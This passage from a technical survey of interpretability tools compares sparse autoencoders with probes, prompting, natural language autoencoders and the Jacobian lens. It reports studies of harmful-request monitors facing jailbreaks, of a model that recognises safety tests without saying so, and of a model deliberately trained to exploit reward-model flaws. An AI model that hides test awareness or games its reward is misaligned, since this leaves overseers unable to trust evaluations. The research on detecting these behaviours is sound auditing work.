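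This conflicts with Chanin and colleagues' view that changing an SAE's size or sparsity is not enough to prevent absorption. The two results may depend on different sparsity rules. An L1 penalty always favors using one latent over two, whereas a TopK SAE with enough active latents gains little from using one fewer. However, Peng and colleagues have not yet tested their predictions on residual streams, where Chanin and colleagues found absorption.

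The theory agrees with part of the synthetic result, since the SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues also recovered the most common features first. But those SAEs had as many latents as there were features, so T(m) was zero and the guarantee would have covered every feature. Three of the four designs still missed nearly all the features.

The synthetic result is consistent with the theorem, which applies only to an SAE whose reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. The true dictionary could have brought the error close to zero, but the trained SAEs left about 30 per cent of the variance unexplained. The artificial data may also have broken the theorem's assumption that the directions are distinct enough. The result therefore suggests that ordinary training can stop far short of the dictionaries the theorem describes. Nobody knows the lowest possible error for a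 real model, so researchers can't check whether an SAE's error is low enough for the theorem to apply.

The persistence of latents is encouraging, but 70 per cent of 4,096 latents is only about 2,900, or 2 per cent of the latents in the largest SAE. This is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger dictionaries overlap less, because most of the additional latents are for rarer patterns. Persistence is also not evidence against the Apollo argument, since common patterns in the text would recur in SAEs of every size whether or not the model used them.

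### How reliable the benchmarks are

Researchers usually compare SAE designs with SAEBench, a standard set of tests that includes the probing and editing tests above. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits SAEBench by repeating the tests on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracking scores during SAE training, and comparing scores with true feature recovery on artificial data.

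Two of the tests remove latents and measure the effect on classifiers. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that confuses two concepts, such as profession and gender, and checks whether removing the latents for one of them corrects the confusion. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) checks whether removing the latents for one class harms that class's classifier more than it harms the classifiers for other classes.

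The table shows how far apart two single-run scores must be for Chanin to consider the difference reliable. It also shows the rank correlation between the scores and how well the latents' directions matched the true ones. Chanin couldn't run the interpretability and editing tests on artificial data because they need real text or a real model.

| Test | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with true recovery |
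|---|---|---|
| Probing, one latent | 0.035 | 0.48 to 0.70 |
| Interpretability | 0.016 | – |
| Editing | 0.004 | – |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.031 | 0.65 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.086 | −0.64 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.039 | 0.60 |

Chanin advises against using SCR and TPP at all. With 10 latents removed, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. At that setting, TPP scores had almost no correlation with recovery of the true features (−0.03), and with 50 or more latents removed, they fell as SAEs trained for longer.

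Probing was more reliable, but in the main comparison the fully trained SAE and the best restricted one differed by only 0.03, and comparing two single runs can reliably detect only differences of at least 0.035. Probing also doesn't distinguish well between good SAEs. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE identified single features with over 99 per cent accuracy, although the average cosine similarity between their latents and the matching true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The most reliable test was a newer version of probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5.

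Even that version often failed to distinguish between SAEs with the small design differences researchers usually want to compare. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka SAE designs, each from three random seeds, and calculated 34 scores for them. Only seven scores showed differences between the designs that were clearly larger than chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several of the other scores, a different design did best for each of the three seeds.

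## Sparse autoencoders against linear probes and prompting

Benchmarks such as SAEBench mostly compare SAEs with each other. In 2025, several groups tested whether SAEs are better than simpler tools at the practical tasks of detecting a concept in a text and steering a model towards a concept. The simpler tools included linear probes, the difference between two averages, and prompting, which means asking the model in words.

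### Two ways to get a direction from labels

A linear probe and a difference of means both start from activation vectors for two sets of texts, one with the concept and one without it. A linear probe learns a list of weights w and an offset b, which turn a vector x into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Training chooses w and b to minimise

L = −Σ [ y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P) ]

where y is 1 for texts with the concept and 0 for the others. This is ordinary logistic regression, usually with a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting.

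A difference-of-means direction needs no training. You average the vectors in each set and subtract:

w = mean(x with the concept) − mean(x without it)

To detect the concept in a new text, you take the dot product of the text's vector with w. To steer the model, you add a multiple of w to its activations.

The two methods can give different directions. Suppose a concept adds 1 to the first of two dimensions, while something unrelated adds 2 or −2 to both.

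| | Without the concept | With the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Activation vectors | (2, 2), (−2, −2) | (3, 2), (−1, −2) |
| Mean | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Readings along (1, 0) | 2, −2 | 3, −1 |
| Readings along (1, −1) | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The difference of means is (1, 0), which is what the concept adds, so it is a good direction for steering. It is a poor detector here, because one text without the concept scores higher than one with the concept. A probe can learn (1, −1), which cancels the unrelated variation and separates the texts perfectly. But adding (1, −1) to a vector also lowers the second dimension, which the concept doesn't change.

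Both methods need labelled examples of each concept. An SAE can be trained without labels, but using it for a particular concept still requires finding the right latent, which labels make easier.

### 113 classification tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each text, they took Gemma-2-9B's activation vector at the last token and passed it through SAEs from Gemma Scope. To build an SAE probe, they kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. Five baselines used the activation vector directly: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

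They expected SAEs to help most in difficult conditions, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful latents should have less chance to overfit. They tested four:

| Condition | Design |
|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples |
| Unbalanced classes | 5 to 95 per cent of examples positive |
| Noisy labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped |
| Distribution shift | Eight tasks with altered test texts, for example in another language |

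Someone who tries enough SAEs will find one that beats the baselines on a given task by luck. To guard against this, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who has a set of methods (a "quiver of arrows"), chooses the one that scores best on validation data, and then uses it on separate test data. If SAEs are useful, adding SAE probes to the set should raise the average test score.

With plentiful, balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, adding SAE probes did not meaningfully improve the score at any setting. Validation data would mislead the practitioner under noisy labels or distribution shift, so the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression and found that the SAE probe did worse on average.

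One of the tasks with distribution shift was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English prompts but only 0.64 on French translations of them, because it detected the English words rather than the concept and did not respond to the French phrase at all.

Anthropic had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using each latent's highest value anywhere in the text instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. They then added a baseline probe that also reads every token and learns which to weight most, and the SAEs' share fell to 8.7 per cent. The forum post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes this as a recurring pattern in the project, in which promising results for SAEs disappeared once the researchers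 found a strong baseline.

None of these methods ignored which dimension each value came from. No published work seems to compare Levinson's pooled densities with linear probes or SAEs on the same data. Brzezinka's work comes closest. In it, a linear probe did better than a single pooled statistic, activation spread, on the same names. The quiver design would suit a fuller test, since researchers could add a pooled classifier to the set and see whether the average score rises.

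### Harmful requests in unfamiliar forms

A safety monitor has to recognise harmful requests even when they look different from its training examples. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested this in 2025 on Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on 4,046 harmful and harmless prompts. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to make a model comply. Some of the harmless ones looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a harmful text. The shifted test set had 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with different jailbreaks and different kinds of harmless prompts that looked harmful.

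A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the shifted test. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 latents did almost perfectly on new prompts like those in the training data but was clearly worse on the shifted ones. The team had expected the probe with fewer inputs to generalise better. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activation vectors. For the original SAEs, this lowered AUROC by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on shifted ones. The drop of 0.048 is large because the probes went from misranking about one pair in 1,000 to about one in 20.

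This and parallel work led Smith and colleagues to lower the priority of SAE research. They cited the results of Kantamneni and colleagues, negative findings on steering and on removing knowledge from models, and known faults such as absorption. They planned instead to compare models and to study models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason at length. They expected SAEs to remain useful in some situations, but not to transform the field.

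Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect SAE might not beat an ordinary probe on this task. Marks argued that the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, and that this could be false however good the SAE is. A member of the DeepMind team replied that it would have been acceptable for the SAEs to do slightly worse than the probe, but that such a large gap suggests they had not found the right concepts. Smith and colleagues also say that, in hindsight, they are unsure whether an ideal SAE should have beaten the probe.

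Marks's objection applies to the probes trained on a few latents, but it is weaker against the probes trained on reconstructions, which could use every dimension and still did worse. The SAE's reconstructions had lost information that helps to recognise harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detection and steering. It took 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope latents. Methods that need labels trained on 144 examples per concept, half of them written by GPT-4o-mini to include the concept. The detection test also contained difficult negatives, which used a related word in a different sense.

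In the steering test, the model answered general instructions while a method pushed it towards the concept. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a 0 on any rating makes the overall score 0. For methods with an adjustable strength, the researchers used half of the instructions to choose the best setting and the other half to test it.

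The table gives averages over the four layers. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added weights. ReFT-r1, the paper's own method, trains one direction both to detect a concept and to steer the model toward it.

| Method | Labelled examples? | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Yes | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Yes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
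| Difference of means | Yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | No | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labels | Yes | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | Yes | 0.914 | – |

The linear probe and the difference of means were equally good at detection, but the probe was much worse at steering, as in the two-dimensional example above. The difference of means steered better than the SAE on 58.7 per cent of concepts, counting ties as half a win, so its advantage was far from uniform.

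Most of the SAE's deficit in detection came from its automatic labels. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples instead of the labels to choose a latent, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Steering did not improve, so the latent that best detects a concept is not necessarily good for producing it.

A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 on the detection test without using the model's activations. The test is therefore fairly easy, and a high score on it is weak evidence that a method reads activations well. The steering test is harder to pass with superficial cues. Prompting leads on that test, which is unsurprising because these models were trained to follow instructions.

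In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied that AxBench had underestimated SAEs by relying on poor labels. They relabelled Gemma Scope latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by topic. For each latent, they measured the share of tokens in each post that activated it, then looked for the tag that this share predicted best. They removed tags with few posts and latents with little effect on the output, then kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs from each site.

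At several sites, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but below prompting. Scores fell only modestly when the researchers left out the filter for effects on the output, which suggests that latents chosen only for matching a topic often affect what the model writes about it.

The comparison with LoRA favors the SAEs in two ways. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench and did not rerun LoRA on their simpler labels, which also raised the scores for prompting. Their method also chose concepts for which the SAE had a good latent, whereas someone who wants to steer a model usually has a particular concept in mind.

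### Known and unknown concepts

In their position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng and colleagues argue that these negative results all concern concepts somebody had named in advance. To detect harmful intent, for example, you can collect examples and train a probe. But if you want to know which properties of a headline attract readers, you can't label examples of the concept because you don't yet know what it is. An SAE provides a long list of candidates to search. The answer may be a familiar concept, such as surprise, and is "unknown" only in that the researcher doesn't know beforehand that it is the answer.

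The position paper's main example is a 2025 study led by Rajiv Movva, who also co-wrote the position paper. Movva's team trained an SAE on embeddings of texts such as news headlines, chose the latents that best predicted an outcome such as reader engagement, and turned those latents' labels into hypotheses. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than of those produced by prompting a language model, by topic models or from short word sequences, and human raters found them more helpful.

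Errors in an SAE do less harm when it is used to generate hypotheses than when it is used for detection. If a latent suggests that headlines about protests attract readers, a researcher can label the headlines directly and test the idea without the SAE. In detection, an unreliable latent produces wrong answers.

Peng and colleagues drew the distinction after most of the results were known, so the fact that it sorts them is limited evidence for it. Discovery also needs its own baselines. Smith and colleagues found, for example, that a latent that responded to question marks was among the best at separating their harmful and harmless prompts, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this difference before training their final probes, and that should have helped the linear probe too.

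Kantamneni and colleagues similarly used an SAE to discover that the ChatGPT texts in a dataset of human and ChatGPT text were more likely to end in a full stop. They could also discover this without an SAE, by running the ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and seeing that it responded most strongly to punctuation. An SAE can still split a difference into several labelled parts, while a probe gives only one direction.

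### Comparing models through what they write

A harder test of discovery is to find how two models behave differently without knowing what to look for. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, passed the models' responses through Llama 3.3 70B and an SAE with about 61,500 labelled latents. They looked for latents active in more of one model's responses than the other's, turned them into hypotheses, and had a language model check each hypothesis against the responses. In the baselines, a language model read pairs of responses, listed the differences, and summarised or clustered them.

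The SAE's hypotheses described larger differences on average than the baselines' did, and the baselines cost two to eight times as much. One finding was that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models.

SAEs also did better at finding unexpected combinations of properties. Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with unusual combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the combinations, while a language model that read the whole collection found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025), however, found that topic models built from SAE activations were comparable to existing ones on standard benchmarks, though better on short and abstract texts.

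The advantage in comparing models did not hold up against a stronger baseline. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) improved both methods, tested the resulting hypotheses on 500 new prompts, and replaced Jiang and colleagues' measure, which combines how often a hypothesis applies with how often it points to the right model. Under that measure, a hypothesis that applies to 10 per cent of prompts and is always right scores 10 points, the same as one that applies to every prompt and is right 55 per cent of the time (55 − 45 = 10).

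When the two quantities were measured separately, the SAE method and the language model scored about equally on both, and on how interesting their hypotheses were. The language model's hypotheses were more abstract. For example, the share of responses with tables rose from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The language model reported more use of tables to organise information, while the SAE method reported more of the pipe and hyphen characters used to draw them. In another comparison, only the language model detected that one model's responses averaged 68 tokens and the other's 496. An SAE may still need less computation when there are many models to compare, because its record of each response can be reused.

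Neither method found the hidden behaviour in a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is a woman. The assumption hardly ever appeared in the responses, and both methods read only responses. Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the model's own activations might have revealed it.

Marks argues that such access could be most valuable when a concept is known but there is no labelled data for it. In earlier work, Marks and others had a classifier that was meant to predict people's professions but also relied on gender. They could correct it without gender labels by inspecting latents and removing those related to gender. Simply deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too. Marks still considers the general argument sound but is less confident that the method will work on harder problems. In an auditing exercise where SAEs had looked like the best tool, searching the training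 data by meaning also proved to be a good baseline.

### Latents that predict errors

An auditor who reads a model's own activations has to distinguish latents that predict a failure from latents that cause it. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, using Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters answering multiple-choice questions from eight datasets. Classifiers using the SAE latents at the last token of the prompt distinguished wrong from right answers with an average AUROC of 0.715.

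Many latents predicted errors for superficial reasons, so the researchers varied the prompt's wording and the order of the answers, and discarded latents that depended strongly on these, on the letter of the correct answer or on the question's topic. They also required evidence from at least two datasets. About 81,000 candidates were tested this way, and 2,205 passed. From the best 300, the researchers chose 55 whose directions pointed towards or away from the correct answer's letter. They edited these latents one at a time by raising them or by setting them to zero or to their average.

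Editing the chosen latents in the question or the answer options shifted the model's preference between the correct answer and the strongest wrong one by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for random active latents. These edits corrected 0.189 per cent of wrong answers, against 0.058 per cent for the random ones. The chosen latents had more influence than chance would explain, but the effect was tiny and did not consistently favour the correct answer. In about 41,000 edits, 35 wrong answers became right and 36 right answers became wrong. At the last token of the prompt, the chosen latents had less influence than random ones.

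Nourbakhsh and colleagues also adapted HalluSAE, an existing method for detecting false answers with SAE latents. It predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.775, but classifiers built from random active latents reached 0.761. As with the frozen decoders in the previous section, good prediction did not require specially chosen latents. About 95 per cent of the latents HalluSAE used failed the screening for superficial causes. Editing them shifted the model's preferences about ten times as much as editing latents that passed the screening, at the same position, but did not correct detectably more answers.

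The study found no latent that reliably causes errors. It changed only one latent at a time, so it could have missed errors that depend on several latents acting together, or on a single latent that others compensate for when it is removed.

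## Reading whole activation vectors without a sparse dictionary

Editing one latent at a time can miss an effect that depends on many latents together. Three methods from 2026 work with the whole activation vector without splitting it into sparse latents. A generative meta-model learns which vectors a language model tends to produce. A natural language autoencoder describes a vector in sentences, and the Jacobian lens turns a vector into a ranked list of words.

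### A diffusion model of activations

Diffusion models, best known for generating images, learn to remove noise from data. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained them on one billion residual-stream vectors from the middle layer of a Llama model. They did this for two Llama models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Each training example mixes an activation vector z₀ with Gaussian noise ε:

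z_t = (1 − t) z₀ + t ε

Here t runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (only noise). The meta-model receives z_t and t and predicts ε − z₀, the difference between the noise and the data. To generate a new vector, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in small steps.

A pooled histogram shows only how common each single value is, while a denoiser has to learn which values occur together (their joint distribution). Suppose the vectors have two dimensions and are always (1, 1) or (−1, −1), equally often. Their pool is half ones and half minus ones, as it would be for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If t is 0.5 and the noisy vector is (1, −0.1), the best estimate of the original second value is −0.20 from the noisy second value alone, but 0.95 from both noisy values, because the first makes (1, 1) far more likely. The meta-model can only reach the lower error that comes from using both values by learning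 how the dimensions depend on each other. It processes one token's vector at a time, so it learns nothing about how the vectors at different tokens are related.

For the smaller Llama, the loss fell smoothly with the amount of computation C used in training:

L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1 C^−0.169

Each 60-fold increase in computation halves the distance to the floor of 0.52. Luo and colleagues also compared generated vectors with real ones using the Fréchet distance, which measures how far two sets differ in their means and covariances. The largest meta-model for the smaller Llama scored 0.53, against 1.99 for a public SAE's reconstructions and 0.22 for two sets of real vectors. For the larger Llama, the figures were 5.93, 6.91 and 2.60. A Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real vectors would score perfectly, so a good score doesn't show that the meta-model has learned rare combinations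 or heavy tails.

The meta-model can repair activations after steering. A long steering vector can push an activation outside the range the language model normally produces, which makes the output repetitive. Luo and colleagues mixed the steered vector with noise, up to t = 0.5, and removed the noise in 20 steps, which gives a similar but more typical vector. When they steered the larger Llama with 500 SAE latents, the repair made the output match the latents' labels more strongly at the same level of fluency. The repair helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as the average activation.

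The meta-model's hidden units also track concepts. On the 113 classification tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues collected, the best single unit for each task had an average AUROC of 0.87 on the larger Llama, compared with 0.77 for the best residual-stream dimension and 0.76 for the best SAE latent. But an SAE's encoder has only one linear step, while the meta-model has many layers and could compute a concept that the language model never does. Bricken and colleagues had avoided stronger encoders for this reason.

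Unlike a sparse dictionary, a diffusion model does not require researchers to assume that activations are sums of a few directions. But it is a second network, with up to 3.4 billion parameters, and its units need labels too. Luo and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that a high diffusion loss could flag unusual activations. Levinson proposed the same use for pooled tails. In the two-dimensional example, the diffusion loss would flag (1, −1), although both of its values are common in the pool.

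### Turning activations into sentences

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids the labelling step by producing text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for several of Anthropic's Claude models. An NLA consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation vector in place of a token and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and predicts the vector. Training minimises

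L = ‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the activation vector scaled to length one, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstructor's prediction.

A plain copy of a language model writes nonsense when it receives a mid-layer activation as if it were a token. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would have to keep track of to predict the next words. They trained the verbalizer to write these lists from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. After this stage the NLA explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance. Reinforcement learning then repeats four steps:

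1. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation.
2. The reconstructor predicts a vector from each description.
3. An update makes the verbalizer more likely to write the descriptions that gave the smallest errors, with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point.
4. Another update moves the reconstructor's predictions closer to the true vector.

The finished NLAs explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance. The two models could in principle have done this with a private code, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

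### What auditors found with the descriptions

An auditor can read the descriptions without first choosing a concept to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and in one such case the descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the answer began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they then found such examples.

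Editing a description can also steer the model. When Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", the researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. About half the time, the line then ended in "mouse" or "house", although some of the new lines were odd. The description had therefore captured something that affects the output.

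Another use is to look for signs that a model recognises a safety test without saying so in its response. The researchers described the activations at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the response if any description referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5 per cent of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of these the model never mentioned being tested. They also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing evaluations. These rates depend on the number of tokens sampled, so they are useful for comparing conditions but don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test.

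One auditing benchmark used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which score answers during training. It had learned about the flaws from synthetic documents about a nonexistent research paper. AI agents with an NLA could identify this cause without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. Agents that could search only the pretraining data found these documents almost immediately, and the NLA gave them no advantage.

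The verbalizer in this test started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained what the target had learned from the documents. The agents' success therefore doesn't show how much of a description came from the activation and how much from the verbalizer's weights. This may not matter to an auditor, but it makes the result weaker evidence that an NLA reads activations.

### Invented details

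*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A language model used only the NLA's description to pick the text's real continuation from ten candidates. It also compared each claim in the description with the original text. The table gives percentages.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
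|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct continuation | 98.0 | 96.6 | 98.2 | 99.0 |
| Claims that the text contradicts or does not support | 92.6 | 83.1 | 76.3 | 76.4 |

The second row probably overstates how often the descriptions are wrong about the activation, because a correct statement about what the model plans to write next could count as unsupported. Many of the errors are real, though. For a text that gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave three wrong names (Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell), but it did convey that the text is about somebody's real name.

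The loss doesn't penalise such errors directly. Suppose a verbalizer always wrote "Paris" for activations about London and "London" for activations about Paris. The reconstructor could learn the swap and rebuild both vectors perfectly. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, that a description can identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. The first training stage and the penalty on drifting make a complete swap unlikely, but the verbalizer could still write the right kind of sentence with a wrong name in it.

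Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training continued. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models, the share of unsupported claims rose as reconstruction improved.

The loss can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely vectors, pointing right, left, up and down. The description "horizontal" rules out two of them, but the average of the remaining two is zero, the same as the average of all four, so the description doesn't improve the reconstruction. Their Flow-NLA replaces the reconstructor with a diffusion model that receives a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description. If the noisy vector lies between right and up, "horizontal" shows that the original pointed right, and the loss rewards the verbalizer for saying so. Flow-NLA kept most of the gains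 in usefulness while limiting the growth of unsupported claims.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found other signs that reconstruction is an imperfect target. An NLA for Qwen3-8B improved on all their tests during the first 100 training steps. After that, its descriptions became less useful for dating a book or naming the method behind a mathematical answer, even though reconstruction kept improving. Rewarding true claims during a short final stage made the descriptions more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague.

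These checks cover only claims about the text, which an auditor can read anyway. An auditor most needs claims about what a model suspects or plans, but there is nothing to compare those with directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting broad themes over details and giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, because recurring claims were more often true. They also check important findings with other methods.

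*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and Spiesberger, 2026) describes a model that receives a direction and writes example texts that should activate it strongly. Anyone can check these texts by running them through the original model and measuring the cosine similarity between the resulting activations and the direction. The version for Qwen3.6-27B reproduced new activations more closely than an NLA did. As with SAE latents, someone still has to work out what the examples have in common.

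NLAs also take a lot of compute. The reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, and describing each activation then requires generating hundreds of tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens (J-lens) gives much less detail than an NLA, but it doesn't use a second language model that could add false details. It improves on the logit lens, an older method that takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the matrix that normally converts the last layer's vector into token scores. The logit lens works only if the model stores a concept in the same direction in the middle layer as in the last.

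Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use derivatives to account for the layers in between. The derivative of one vector with respect to another is a matrix, called a Jacobian, which shows how much each value of the first changes when we slightly change each value of the second. They calculated the Jacobian of the final-layer vectors with respect to the activation at layer l, and averaged it over 1,000 texts:

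J_l = mean of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t, for all t′ ≥ t

lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

Here t is the position of the activation, t′ is the same or a later position, W_U is the matrix that produces token scores, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one. Sorting the tokens by share gives a list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, at position t or later.

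To see what averaging does, suppose a model has two dimensions and two words, and its final two values are the words' scores. The later layers turn (a, b) into (a + 4 ReLU(b), b), and b is positive on half of all tokens. The first score changes by 4 per unit of b when b is positive and by 0 when b is negative, so the average is 2. J therefore has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1).

| Activation | Logit lens | J-lens | Real scores |
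|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0, 1 | 2, 1 | 4, 1 |
| (0, −1) | 0, −1 | −2, −1 | 0, −1 |

The J-lens ranks the right word first for (0, 1), where the logit lens fails, but it ranks the wrong word first for (0, −1). The J-lens describes an activation's average effect, which may differ from its effect in a particular text.

Fitting a linear map from activations to outputs would also give one matrix per layer, and the tuned lens, another older method, does something similar. But as Neel Nanda explains in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026), a fitted map also picks up whatever usually accompanies a concept, including conclusions the model reaches only in later layers. A derivative, by contrast, measures only the effect of a tiny change. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to skip to the final answer when a problem has an unspoken intermediate step.

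### Do models use the words in the lens?

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", its J-lens readout at intermediate layers includes "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, these swaps produced the intended new answer in 70 per cent of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent for Haiku 4.5.

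They also measured how much of an activation these word directions account for by approximating it with a sum of at most 25 of them, a sparse decomposition that the ordinary readout doesn't need. The approximation never captured more than about 10 per cent of the variance. Yet in another set of two-step questions, swapping only the part of an intermediate concept's direction captured this way changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 28 per cent, and in 6 per cent when the researchers stopped the change from re-entering the word directions at later layers. Explained variance is therefore a poor guide to how much a direction matters for reasoning.

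The model also uses the remaining 90 per cent. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in this way and asked for a famous author in the language of a Spanish passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. With the same replacement, it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. When it continued a text with fixed-width lines, it broke the lines at the right place, though no number appeared in the lens. An auditor who relied on the J-lens would miss computations like these.

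Concepts that take several tokens to write are also hard to find. Readouts from roughly the first third of the model are mostly noise, and Barez and colleagues put the informative range at about 38 to 92 per cent of the depth of Sonnet 4.5.

Each J-lens direction belongs to a known token, so it comes with a label, unlike an SAE feature. Fitting the lens also takes little text. Nanda and two collaborators used 25 short texts to fit one for Qwen 3.6 27B, and the original paper's tests suggest that ten would be almost as good as 1,000. Nanda expects SAEs to cover more of the important concepts, but also many more unimportant ones, and considers the J-lens better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

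There is still little evidence on how reliable the J-lens is. A commenter on Nanda's review used a public J-lens for Qwen2.5-7B to detect when the model had followed a hint without saying so. It scored 0.746, while a classifier based on word counts scored 0.690, a smaller difference than the commenter had required in advance. The forum post *J-Lens* reports an attempted replication on GPT-2, in which the logit lens did better than the J-lens at all 11 layers tested, even after the author refitted the J-lens on 150 sequences. That may be because the model is small or because of how the author fitted the lens, but it is a reason not to assume that the method works on every model.

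### Later versions of the lens

Computing a Jacobian means working backwards from the last layer, so errors can build up over more layers when the activation comes from an early one. *R-lens* (Blank and colleagues, 2026) reduces these errors by treating some nonlinear parts of the model, including the divisor in the normalisation step, as constants during the backward pass. In one prompt about the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at layer 2 with the R-lens and layer 14 with the J-lens. The R-lens also found intermediate concepts more often in most of the models tested, though not in the smallest ones. This suggests that the J-lens's early readouts are noisy partly because of the method, and not because early layers contain nothing that can be put into words.

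In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey, in *Circuits Updates*, presented the J++ lens, which adds a correction for averaging over very different tokens. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, write it as

J⁺⁺ = Σᵢ wᵢ Jᵢ

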